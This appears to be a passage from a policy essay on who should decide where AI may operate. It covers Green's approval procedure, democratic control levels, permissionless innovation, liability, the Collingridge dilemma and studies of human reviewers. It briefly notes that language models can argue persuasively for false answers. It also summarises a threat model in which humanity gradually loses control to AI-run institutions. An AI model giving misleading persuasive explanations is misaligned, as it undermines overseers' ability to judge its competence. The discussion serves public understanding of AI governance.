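| humans want to make | A computer diagnoses illness far better than doctors, so using it saves lives |
| humans can make more competently | The work is so dull or dangerous that sparing people is worth some loss of skill |
| humans cannot override | Computers drive more safely than people, and accidents soar when people take over |

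Moor would keep computers out in every case only from decisions about our basic goals and values, including how to rank them. Whether computers should make other decisions depends on whether using them in a particular situation serves those goals better. This is still an argument for deciding about each domain, because Moor held that people have a continuing duty to ask what shows that the computer is competent and why using it is better than using a person. He warned that economic incentives would discourage people from asking.

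Moor's reliance on a computer's stated reasons is harder to defend today than his demand for evidence. The debate experiments showed that language models can write a persuasive case for a false answer. A good explanation from one is therefore weaker evidence of competence than it was with MYCIN, whose explanations came from the rules it had used. In sentencing, where there are no known correct answers to check against, a court then has less evidence for judging whether the system is competent.

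### Why Green would not leave it to reviewers

Moor did not say who should ask these questions, or what should happen if nobody does. Green offers an answer for governments. He starts by arguing that they tend to require human review of an algorithm instead of asking whether to use it at all. These rules reassure the public that a flawed system is safe, but his survey of the research suggests that reviewers mostly cannot provide the promised protection.

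Human oversight policies also shift blame onto the people who use an algorithm. Austria's public employment service praised an algorithm for its objectivity and precision, but when people raised concerns, it described the algorithm as merely a second opinion for staff to review. When a false face recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent Black man, the companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigation. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put the system into use.

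Green also finds a contradiction in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's reasoning in *State v. Loomis*. The court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. But judges have no reason to consult a score that can never change a sentence. If the score can change it, he argues, the court should have asked whether an algorithm ought to alter a defendant's sentence at all.

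### Green's two-stage procedure

Green proposes requiring a government agency to justify an algorithm before using it for high-stakes decisions. In the first stage, the agency writes a report that covers the following steps.

1. It checks whether the use crosses a *red line*, meaning a use that is unacceptable however accurate the system is. Green cites calls to treat police face recognition and predictive policing in this way.
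2. It works out how much individual discretion the decision needs.
3. It shows that the algorithm is trustworthy. Tests on the actual task must find it accurate and fair, and the agency must be open about the code, the training data and how developers built the system. Higher stakes call for stricter tests.
4. If people are to work with the algorithm or oversee it, the agency shows by experiment that they can. Researchers start with laypeople in a laboratory, because such studies are quick and carry little risk, and then test the professionals who would use the system. The agency also plans how to monitor them afterwards, for example by checking whether staff override the algorithm more often for one racial group than another.

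In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or a democratically accountable body reviews it. The agency may not start using the algorithm until it has approval.

The discretion test in step 2 draws on a distinction between rules and standards. A rule specifies in advance which facts lead to which outcome, so a machine may be able to apply it. Under a standard, an official must weigh goals that may conflict in a case nobody could classify beforehand. Green thinks algorithms may suit pure prediction, but not decisions that balance a prediction against other considerations. For example, an algorithm might estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date, but a judge deciding whether to jail the defendant until trial must also consider what detention would do to that person and how much risk the public should bear.

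Green combines discretion with trustworthiness to suggest who should decide.

| | The decision needs little discretion | The decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit | People alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | People, with help from the algorithm only where rigorous research shows a benefit |

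The lower left cell shows that Green does not want governments to reject all algorithms. He calls it imprudent to rely only on human judgment for every decision, and warns that too much human involvement could make some decisions worse. He also treats the cells as the ends of a scale, where the more discretion a decision needs, the more trustworthy the algorithm must be.

One premise of the test now needs revision. Green wrote in 2022 that algorithms follow predetermined rules and cannot adapt to unusual circumstances. This fairly describes a risk score built from a fixed list of facts, but a language model can read a defendant's letter and respond to a detail that no designer anticipated. The model may respond badly, but rigidity is no longer a sufficient reason to keep it out. The case for human discretion must therefore rest more on who should answer for the decision, and on Weizenbaum's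 claim that some decisions require a person's understanding.

The public's power at the approval stage would depend on the model an agency follows. For local government, Green points to the Cambridge ordinance, under which a department reports on the proposed uses, effects and governance of a surveillance technology, and the City Council discusses the report at an open meeting before it votes. For state and federal agencies, he suggests a version of *notice and comment*, the American procedure in which an agency announces a proposed regulation, invites comments and explains how the final version responds to them. Courts can check whether the agency responded. But the agency writes the final rule, so unless someone else must approve it, the public has only a right to be heard.

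### Which collective should decide

Berry suggests calling a problem "uncomputable" in an ethical sense when society considers it inappropriate for computers, even if a computer could solve it. Someone then has to establish what society considers inappropriate. Weizenbaum told McCarthy that people do not need expert guidance on moral questions, which is a reason to involve the general public but doesn't explain how to do so.

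"Democratising AI" often refers to wider access to AI, wider participation in building it or wider sharing of its profits, which Seger and colleagues distinguish from democratic control over decisions about it. These four goals can conflict. For example, the public could reduce access by voting to let only licensed users run a risky system.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale of democratic control called the Democracy Levels framework. It measures how much power a company, regulator or other *unilateral authority* has handed to a democratic process, such as an election or an assembly of citizens drawn by lot.

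| Level | What the democratic process does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, because the authority decides alone |
| 1 | It gives advice, which the authority interprets as it likes |
| 2 | It writes a complete decision, which takes effect unless the authority changes or vetoes it under procedures or criteria set in advance |
| 3 | It makes a binding decision within its remit, if that decision is feasible |
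| 4 | It makes binding decisions and starts automatically when a set condition arises, such as the planned release of a new model |
| 5 | It also decides when and how to use democratic processes, through a system of checks and balances |

Collective authority has to be binding, so a company or regulator has clearly handed it over only at level 3 and above. At level 2, whether it has done so depends largely on how easily the company or regulator can use its veto.

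A higher level is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that an authority could bind itself to a poor decision if participants are unrepresentative or ill informed, or if someone can manipulate the process. They therefore ask separately about the quality of the process, the authority's ability to follow the result and the public's trust in it. An organisation can use different levels for different subjects, or make a decision binding for a limited period such as two years.

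The framework takes no position on which decisions should be democratic, but Ovadya and colleagues think the moral case for handing one over is stronger when three conditions hold:

- The decision affects third parties, who bear costs or receive benefits that the authority does not.
- Those people cannot easily or reasonably opt out of the effects.
- The effects are large enough to justify the cost of a democratic process.

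Police face scanning in a city centre meets all three conditions. It affects everyone who walks past, they can avoid it only by staying away, and there are many of them. Asking a chatbot for a birthday poem meets none. Therapy is harder to classify. An adult who tries a therapy chatbot bears most of the consequences and can stop using it. But a patient may have no real choice if a health service offers only the chatbot. And if Weizenbaum was right about the effect on culture, machine therapy also affects people who never use it.

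Ovadya and colleagues' examples include how safe a model must be before a company releases it, limits on relationships between people and AI, and whether AI agents may replace human workers. The last two are decisions about where AI may operate.

Critics object that governments should simply regulate, because companies have dealt poorly with the wider harms of their products. Ovadya and colleagues agree that government action is crucial but argue that it isn't enough, because companies know more about their systems and can act faster, some governments are undemocratic, and AI crosses borders. These are good reasons for companies to consult the public as well, but weaker reasons to let a company's own process decide whether AI should enter a domain, because its competitors need not follow the result.

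### What assemblies and companies have asked the public

In a *citizens' assembly*, people chosen by lot hear evidence, discuss a question and make recommendations. To show how an assembly might address AI, Ovadya and colleagues describe an imaginary one for the UK government.

| | The imaginary UK assembly |
|---|---|
| Size | 100 people, matched to the population by age, gender, region, education and home ownership |
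| Time | 60 hours over six full days and four evenings |
| Mandate | To recommend how the UK should address the risks of AI persuasion |
| Effect | The government must reply publicly and has promised to carry out the recommendations it accepts as far as possible, but is not bound by them |

The members could recommend banning AI from political campaigning, a proposal about a domain, but the government could decline. Under the framework's definitions this is level 1, since the assembly advises and the government decides. Ovadya and colleagues note other weaknesses: the organisers set the initial agenda, many small groups would have no member among the 100, and people who rarely take part in politics would be harder to recruit.

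Through its Community Forums on AI, Meta consults a group meant to represent the public. These forums are also at level 1, because they inform the company's policies and products without binding it.

Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI went further by using the public's answers in training. In 2023 the company asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and assess principles for an AI system to follow. Staff removed duplicates, reworded the principles slightly and trained a research model on them. Anthropic later used one of the principles to help train a model it released. Ovadya and colleagues say the exercise could arguably count as a move from level 0 to level 1. It could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had stated beforehand how it would edit the principles and on what grounds it would reject any, and level 3 if it had made a binding promise to adopt the result.

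The participants were deciding how a model should behave, on the assumption that there would be one. Rules about behavior can also determine where a model operates. If the public had written a principle telling the model never to act as a therapist, it would have kept that model out of therapy, but only for as long as Anthropic retained the principle.

Ovadya and colleagues list OpenAI's grant programme, Democratic inputs to AI, with the Anthropic and Meta exercises as early experiments in using democratic processes for "policy or alignment decisions". These could in principle include decisions about where people may use a model. But the word "inputs" suits a level 1 exercise, and they do not credit the programme with transferring any power over such decisions.

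The clearest case of a company giving up power is an older one from social media. Meta's Oversight Board regularly makes binding decisions on whether individual posts stay up, which Ovadya and colleagues place at level 4. Its broader policy opinions are only advisory, which puts them at level 1. Meta did not design the board to represent the public. The company has therefore accepted outside authority over particular cases while keeping control of the general rules, roughly the division that supporters of domain decisions want to reverse.

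Unsurprisingly, companies ask mainly about behaviour. A developer can change how its own model behaves, and a more popular model may sell better. But if it stays out of a domain, it gives up customers to any rival that enters.

### Biased people, costly delays and bad majorities

Keeping AI out of a domain leaves people in charge of it, and people are biased too. Green cites evidence that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. He also cites studies in which judges who overrode risk scores often did so in punitive and racially biased ways. He replies that a government can reject an algorithm and still oversee its officials and reform how they work.

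That reply is fair, but the procedure puts the burden of proof only on those who want to adopt an algorithm. An agency must write a report before it adopts one, but not before it continues to rely on officials who may be doing worse. Green's experiments would partly correct this, since they compare people's decisions with and without the algorithm. An even-handed review would publish the officials' error rates beside the algorithm's.

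Refusal and delay can also cost lives, as Moor's medical example shows. Suppose a hospital is considering a diagnostic tool that will prevent 10 deaths a month if it works and cause 20 extra deaths a month if it doesn't. A review would take six months and always reach the right answer. Starting at once saves 60 people if the tool works. If the tool fails, it kills 20 people for every month until someone notices. Let *p* be the probability that the tool works and *m* the number of months it would take to notice a failure. Starting at once saves more lives on average if:

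60*p* > 20*m*(1 − *p*), or *p* > *m* / (*m* + 3)

| Time to notice a failure | How confident the hospital must be to start at once |
|---|---|
| 6 months | More than 67% |
| 12 months | More than 80% |
| 5 years | More than 95% |

The case for reviewing first is therefore strongest where failures are hard to see in use, and weaker where monitoring is good. A limited trial during the review could also save some of the 60. But the calculation works only because everyone agrees that fewer deaths are better. It could not settle a dispute over values, such as the one about face scanning.

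Ovadya and colleagues accept that democratic processes can be very slow, and hope AI will help. One experimental system, the Habermas Machine, drafts statements that a group might agree on, then revises them after the members rank and criticise them. It does not choose a representative group or inform its members about the subject. Someone who submits a very extreme opinion may also have more influence on the result than others.

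Majorities can also be wrong, or can approve a system that harms other people. Voters whom the police seldom stop may accept face recognition errors that mostly affect a minority. Green's red lines offer some protection, because an agency must rule out unacceptable uses before anyone considers how well the algorithm performs. But they protect a minority reliably only if they are backed by a constitution or a court, since a council that sets its own red lines can change them. A majority can also keep out a tool that would have helped people who have little say. A time limit on each decision would at least force the deciding body to review the evidence again.

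Organised interests may have more influence than either the majority or the minority. An agency that wants an algorithm writes the report on it, probably with information from the vendor. Green notes that American campaigners won local bans on face recognition and predictive policing only after overcoming significant resistance from agencies. A profession that would lose work to AI can also ask a legislature to keep it out. An assembly chosen by lot is harder to lobby in advance than an elected council, but lobbyists can still try to influence the organisers who choose its question and expert witnesses. An independent body could make those choices and publish its reasons before the assembly meets.

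## The case for leaving the choice to developers, buyers and users

Some writers would rather nobody held the power to decide where AI may work, because lobbyists, professions and careless majorities can all misuse it. Developers, buyers and users would instead each decide for themselves. For example, a company could choose to sell a therapy chatbot, a clinic to buy it and a patient to use it, while others remained free to choose differently.

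Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, is a leading advocate of this approach. He calls it *permissionless innovation*, the idea that society thrives when innovators do not need prior approval. In the institute's *Weekend Interview*, he contrasts it with the precautionary principle, which he describes as a "mother, may I" approach to policy. According to the institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, he would make an exception for a technology that poses a concrete, near-term threat, and would use targeted laws against specific abuses.

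In testimony to Congress, Thierer (2025) called the American approach "try-first" and the European one "regulate-first". He asked Congress to override many state AI laws. Under his proposal, federal bodies would oversee the safety of the most advanced models, and Congress could consider new transparency requirements or liability rules. States could still set policy on AI in policing, schools and elections, where local knowledge matters more. This would allow much of Green's procedure, which covers government agencies. The sharper dispute is over private uses, such as therapy, hiring and companionship.

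### Federal policy in 2025 and 2026

Recent federal policy statements take a similar position. In an executive order of December 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), President Donald Trump wrote that AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". Like Thierer, he made exceptions. He asked officials to draft a national law but said it should not override lawful state rules on child safety or on state governments' own use of AI.

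In the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026), Trump attributed American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The law firm Pillsbury notes that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing of AI models. In September, Trump and the leaders of AI companies signed an accord to "self-police" the technology through internal and external reviews, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The vice president spoke the same day in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, Robles reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026).

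At a summit in November, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). Business Standard's headline, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), uses "robust" instead of "globalist", which would extend the objection to strict domestic rules.

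The administration's practice has been less consistent. Adam Conner, a critic of the administration, writes in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models ten days after the June order, removing them from public access. OpenAI then limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and Axios reported in July that the government had approved a broad release. Conner calls this de facto licensing, though it governs when a model reaches the public, not what work people may give it afterwards.

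### Nobody can foresee which uses will help

To close a domain to AI in advance, a legislature has to predict what AI would do there, and experts often predict technology badly. Winter and Bullock recount in *Radical Optionality* that for more than a decade, forecasters repeatedly expected solar power's growth to level off or decline, while the industry grew by roughly 25% a year, or about ninefold in ten years. Weizenbaum made a similar mistake when he objected to speech recognition.

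A mistaken ban can also be harder to detect than a mistaken decision to allow a product, because people hurt by a permitted chatbot can testify, while those a banned one would have helped may never know what they missed. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, add that the rewards for innovation are usually too small even without regulation, and that overly strict rules further reduce experimentation.

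Thierer's historical evidence is the American lead in computing. He credits it to decisions by Congress in the 1990s to let digital technology be "born free", and he blames precautionary rules for devastating Europe's digital economy. This comparison does not isolate the effect of regulation, however. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that the internet began as a US defence research project and that the government supported the later boom with research spending and tax relief.

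Not knowing the future is a stronger reason to oppose permanent bans than to oppose trials. Trials produce evidence, as do Green's experiments. Open sale may produce less, because a million people can use a therapy chatbot without anyone comparing their health with that of similar people who didn't use one.

### Limits can protect established firms and professions

Thierer quotes the maxim that "paperwork favors the powerful". Suppose a rule requires an annual audit that costs $500,000. The audit would take half the revenue of a start-up that earns $1 million a year, but only 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $1 billion. The large company might welcome the rule, because it keeps small rivals out.

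This objection applies to licences and audits, which are forms of conditional entry. An outright ban involves little paperwork, and it mainly protects the people who do the work now. A ban on AI therapy would shield therapists from cheaper competition whether or not chatbots harm patients. Therapists may also know best what can go wrong, so their support for a ban is a reason to ask for evidence of harm from other sources too, rather than a reason to reject the ban.

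Legislators can reduce the burden on start-ups by exempting small firms or paying for their audits. Light regulation also does not remove the influence of established companies. According to Pillsbury, the White House reportedly edited the June order in response to industry's concerns.

### Liability after the harm

If nobody can foresee which uses will cause harm, states can wait until harm occurs and punish those responsible. Thierer argues that every state already has general laws that allow this, and quotes a 2024 statement by the Massachusetts attorney general's office that consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws apply to AI as they would to anything else. For example, a company that falsely advertised its chatbot as a licensed therapist could face a consumer protection case even if no law addressed AI therapy.

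Liability can also prevent harm, because a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to avoid them. The company usually knows more about its product than a legislature does, so it may find a cheaper safeguard than a general rule would require. But the incentive depends on how much of the harm the company expects to pay for.

Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million and prevents $10 million of harm. If the company would have to pay for all the harm, the safeguard saves it $8 million. If only a tenth of the harm leads to compensation, the safeguard saves $1 million in damages and costs twice that, so the company does better without it. In general, a company that cares only about money will buy a safeguard if:

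*c* < *sH*

Here *c* is the cost of the safeguard, *H* is the harm it prevents and *s* is the share of that harm the company expects to pay for. In the example, *s* must exceed 20%.

The share of harm that companies pay for is likely to be high when a robot injures a worker in front of witnesses, but low when software rejects a job application, because the applicant may not know that software made the decision, let alone that it made a mistake. The share also falls if each victim loses too little to justify a lawsuit, or if the company has no money left to pay. Legislators could raise it by requiring companies to disclose their use of AI, keep records and carry insurance. These rules would support liability without banning AI from any domain.

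### The freedom to use an AI service

Thierer says that permissionless innovation is "just about freedom". The argument from freedom does not require AI to be better than a person. An adult may prefer a chatbot because it is cheap or available at three in the morning, or because confiding in a stranger is embarrassing. Someone who believes that adults may make imperfect choices about their own lives needs a strong reason to forbid this one. Montana has passed a "right to compute" law to protect public access to computing resources, and Thierer suggests that other states consider similar laws.

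The argument is most convincing when the person who chooses the system understands what it is and is also the one affected by the results. Age limits and honest labels can deal with some of the cases where this isn't true. But an employer, insurer or health service often chooses for other people, who might want the freedom to refuse AI.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Both sides can appeal to the *Collingridge dilemma*, which David Collingridge described in 1980 (Chesterman, 2023). Early on, a new technology can be controlled, but people know too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow.

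Shen (2026) argues in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma’s Policy Dimension* that AI makes the Collingridge dilemma worse because it develops quickly, works opaquely and spreads across sectors. A new general-purpose model can enter many domains in the week of its release, which leaves little time to learn about its effects before it is too late to act.

Supporters of permissionless innovation conclude that governments should wait, because early rules rest on guesses. Their opponents conclude that governments should act before workers, budgets and customers depend on the technology. The European think tank CFG adds in *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* that thieves could steal a dangerous model, or its developer could release it by accident, before any rule about its use took effect.

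The disagreement is largely about the cost of changing course. Let *q* be the probability that a use of AI is harmful, and *H* the harm it would do before anyone noticed. Let *R* be the cost of removing it once people depend on it, and *B* the benefit that a ban would forgo if the use is harmless. An early ban does better on average if:

*q*(*H* + *R*) > (1 − *q*)*B*

If *B* is 100 and *H* is 50, the answer depends on *R* as follows.

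| Cost of removing the use later (*R*) | An early ban is better if the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|
| 50 | 50% |
| 250 | 25% |
| 850 | 10% |

Waiting gives a better estimate of *q* but raises *R*. A limited trial can improve the estimate while few people depend on the system, so it is a reasonable response to the dilemma for anyone unsure of both numbers.

China's experience supports both conclusions. Its first rules for generative AI, even their terminology, soon became obsolete, and regulators issued new ones less than a year later, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Chicken or the Egg of AI Regulation*. The early rules rested on poor forecasts, but replacing them took months, probably less time than removing an established technology would take. Most governments have preferred to wait. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* attributes this to a greater fear of overregulation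 than of underregulation.

### People who never chose, and harm that lasts

A sale needs only the agreement of a buyer and a seller, but it may harm other people. Job applicants do not choose an employer's screening software, and pedestrians do not choose the software in a passing car. Supporters of the market can answer that these people may also sue. Suing works well for a pedestrian, who knows about the collision, but badly for an applicant, who may not know that the software caused the rejection.

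Compensation also cannot bring back the dead or recover a model that someone has copied and shared. Thierer's exception for concrete, near-term threats would cover some of these cases, but not harm that builds up slowly from many products, none of which is dangerous alone. Liability does not cover such harm either, because no single company caused it.

Suppose a town's only therapy clinic has 500 clients and needs 300 to cover its costs. If 250 switch to a cheaper chatbot, the clinic closes, and the other 250 lose the human therapist they preferred. Every client who left may have made a sensible choice. Some of those who stayed might have paid more to keep the clinic open, but nobody asked the town's residents whether they were willing to lose it.

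### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this reasoning to whole societies. They argue in six steps that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power.

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly serve people's interests, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
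3. If AI takes over these roles, strikes and boycotts lose their force, and institutions have less reason to look after people they no longer need.
4. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI may deliver those things more effectively.
5. Trouble spreads between institutions. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on influencing laws and public opinion.
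6. If enough institutions drift away from human interests together, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may eventually struggle even to survive.

Competition drives the process, because a firm that insists on strict human oversight may lose business to one that gives AI more control. Even managers who dislike the trend therefore have a reason to join it. People also stop training for work they expect AI to do soon, which adds to the pressure. Checking each system's output would not stop this, because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, the drift can continue while every AI system does what its user asked.

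Kulveit and colleagues support the second step with the example of oil-funded states, which depend less on their citizens and can become less accountable to them. The comparison is suggestive, but those states still need human officials and soldiers, so they show only part of the predicted effect. The later steps are forecasts. Kulveit and colleagues also note that American workers have received about 60% of national output for over a century, through many waves of automation. They expect AI to be different because it could replace human thinking in nearly every task, which would leave displaced workers with few other jobs.

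If Kulveit and colleagues are right, leaving each choice to buyers is dangerous, but giving it to governments would not fully solve the problem. Governments also want cheaper administration, stronger armies and more control over their populations. If a state taxed AI profits to support people without jobs, it would depend less on its citizens while they depended more on it. The researchers say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the process.

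Jedlička objects that their account includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People notice what is happening to them, argue about it and organise against it, and these reactions can slow or reverse a trend. He borrows an image from Alex Roland's *War and Technology* (2016), in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. A forecast in which society slides into catastrophe without serious opposition is therefore implausible.

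The objection weakens the forecast, though Kulveit and colleagues did consider whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process, and gave reasons why they might fail. Jedlička's point also doesn't clearly help the case for leaving the choice to the market. Some opponents boycott, but people also organise to demand laws. If public limits on AI are part of what would prevent disempowerment, avoiding them removes some of the protection the objection relies on.

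### Evidence that would favour leaving the choice to the market

Lawsuits are the most direct test of whether liability works. The case for liability would be much stronger if suits had led companies to withdraw AI from a harmful use, or make it safer, soon after the first injuries and for all their customers. Thierer's testimony lists laws that victims could use but cites no case with that result. A large payment years later would be weaker evidence, especially if the company changed nothing.

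Comparisons between places could test the claims about foresight and competition. If one state banned therapy chatbots and a similar state allowed them, researchers could compare patients' health, including that of people who could not afford a therapist. Better results in the state that allowed them would suggest that the ban was a mistake. If a licensing rule drove out small firms without reducing injuries, that would support the argument that limits protect established companies.

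The worry about many separate purchases would be weaker if people could still find affordable human services years after AI entered a domain, and if firms that went back to human staff survived. For the economy as a whole, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of output separately from that of labour and capital, and tracking how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI systems. Supporters of the market could cite a stable labour share as AI use grew, but that evidence would count only if wages were not going to fall later, as the last tasks were automated. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

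## How well people catch the mistakes of AI systems

When an AI system is allowed on the condition that people review its decisions, the reviewers have to correct enough of its mistakes, and leave enough of its correct decisions alone, to justify the risk of allowing it. A review rule can look like a safe compromise even if they don't, because supporters get to use the system and critics get somebody who can stop it.

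### What the rules ask of reviewers

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people only from decisions "based solely on automated processing". If software rejects a loan application and an employee clicks to confirm, the bank can argue that the decision was not solely automated. Green warns that such laws may encourage organisations to add a reviewer for show. European data protection authorities have addressed this risk with guidance that oversight must be meaningful and not "just a token gesture".

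The 20 policies in Green's survey that restrict solely automated decisions are all laws or proposed laws. Several countries outside Europe, including Kenya and South Africa, have copied the European approach. Twelve of the 20 policies let people ask for a human to reconsider a decision afterwards. This helps only people who know about the right and can use it, and by then the harm may already have happened.

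Of the 14 documents that stress officials' discretion, ten concern American risk scores for criminal justice or child welfare. The agencies and companies behind these scores respond to criticism by pointing out that staff are free to disagree. The seven policies that call for "meaningful" involvement suggest that reviewers should have the authority to overrule the system, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information themselves.

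Some guidance adds that a decision should count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the system too often. This is a poor test on its own. If a system is right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer will agree with it 99% of the time and appear to be approving its decisions without checking them.

The EU's AI Act is more detailed. Its Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, credit assessment and policing. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. The article sets no minimum share of errors that they have to catch.

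For remote biometric identification, which includes face recognition in public places, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive the second check for police, border and asylum authorities if it would be disproportionate.

None of these duties applies yet. Those for stand-alone systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, as the National Law Review notes, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July.

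| High-risk system | When Article 14 takes effect |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring or policing | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that are already in use when the duties begin | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Other systems already on the market by then | Only if their design changes significantly |

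The same regulation softened a training requirement. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently, but now they have to take measures to help staff learn about it.

### Why reviewing can be harder than deciding

Automation bias has an opposite, *algorithm aversion*, in which people ignore good advice from a machine, often after seeing it make a mistake. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, suggest that which of the two is more common depends partly on the task. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, such as a fault in an aircraft, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do, where even the best forecaster is often wrong.

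Reviewers therefore have to avoid two opposite errors, which gets harder as the system improves. Green draws on a 1983 argument by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about the "ironies of automation". An organisation usually adopts a system because it outperforms the staff, then asks the same staff to check it. They must judge work better than their own, often without seeing how the system did it, and they get less practice at making the decision themselves.

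Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose the decision is yes or no. Let *e* be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong decisions that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of right decisions that they overturn by mistake. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

*ce* > *f*(1 − *e*)

Suppose reviewers correct half of the wrong decisions and overturn a tenth of the right ones. In 1,000 cases, the results would be as follows.

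| Wrong decisions by the system | Corrected by reviewers | New errors by reviewers | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 80 | 180 |
| 100 | 50 | 90 | 140 |
| 20 | 10 | 98 | 108 |

Reviewers who improve on a poor system's decisions can make a good system's decisions worse, because a good system makes fewer errors for them to catch. If a system is wrong 2% of the time and reviewers catch half its errors, they add more errors than they remove once they overturn more than about 1% of its right decisions. Review might still be worthwhile if the mistakes they catch are much worse than the ones they add. For example, a hospital may accept several unnecessary tests to avoid one missed cancer.

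### Risk scores in experiments and in court

In the United States, some courts use risk scores to help judges decide whether to jail a defendant before trial. Green and Chen tested how such scores affect people's predictions (*Disparate Interactions*, 2019). They recruited 554 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed each person descriptions of 25 real defendants whom courts had released. Participants estimated how likely each defendant was to be arrested again or miss a court date, and earned more for accurate estimates. Some participants also saw a risk score.

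A false positive was a prediction that a defendant would break the terms of release when the defendant did not. The false positive rate was 17.7% for people without the score and 14.8% for people with it, but the score alone did better, at 10.1%. Participants who expressed more confidence performed worse, and participants' opinions of the score's accuracy were not significantly related to how accurate it had been on the cases they saw.

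Green and Chen also measured how far the score moved people's estimates. If people without the score put a defendant's risk at 40%, the score is 60%, and people who see it say 52%, its influence is 12/20, or 0.6. When the score was higher than people's unaided estimate, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. It raised estimates by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experiment gives some evidence that people use the same score differently depending on the defendant's race, but weaker evidence that this changed their conclusions.

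The participants were not judges, and nobody went to jail because of their answers. Green cites punitive overrides in real courts, including frequent decisions to detain people whose scores favored release. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research showing that the racial gap in detention grew in Kentucky after the state introduced a score for bail decisions. Judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants, and judges in whiter counties followed the score more closely.

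Some of these overrides may have been right, since a judge may know something the score leaves out, and nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. But that uncertainty does not explain why judges would treat Black and white defendants differently when their scores are the same. Letting judges overrule a score does not ensure that they correct its errors.

### Face matches in London

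Police officers in London made the opposite mistake by trusting a live face recognition system that was usually wrong. In a study that Green cites, they judged three times as many of its matches to be correct as actually were. They cannot have accepted more than 100% of the matches, so at most a third were correct.

Newer systems make fewer mistakes. In the Western Australian trial, about 97% of alerts were correct, so officers could not have overestimated the system by nearly as much. The London finding doesn't show how carefully officers check a system with so few errors, where those who agree out of habit will nearly always be right. In November 2026, British inspectors found over-reliance on face matches, which suggests that better software has not removed the problem.

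### The child-welfare staff who caught many errors

The most encouraging evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that turns hundreds of pieces of government data into a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool predicts a very high risk that authorities will later remove a child from home, it marks the case for mandatory investigation, which staff can decline only with a supervisor's approval.

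A technical fault then corrupted some of the data, so the tool sometimes showed the wrong score. The county disclosed the fault, which let De-Arteaga and colleagues study how experts respond to errors in real cases. They analysed 11,802 reports and compared the score staff saw with the score the tool should have shown.

| What staff saw | Share of cases they investigated |
|---|---|
| A score of 11 to 15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
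| Any other score of 11 to 15 | About 30% |
| A mandatory investigation label | 66% |
| A mandatory investigation label shown by mistake | 57% |

Staff investigated the cases with wrongly low scores about twice as often as the other cases. If they had simply followed the tool, the first two rows would be the same. The results support their judgment, since more than half of the families they investigated after a wrongly low score went on to receive services, compared with 15% in the other cases.

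Staff were less good at spotting scores that were too high, and noticed them mainly at the top of the scale. They also investigated more than half of the cases the tool had labelled by mistake. Not all of those investigations were errors, since most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones and a case just below the threshold may still deserve a visit. But the success was only partial, because a needless investigation can frighten a family.

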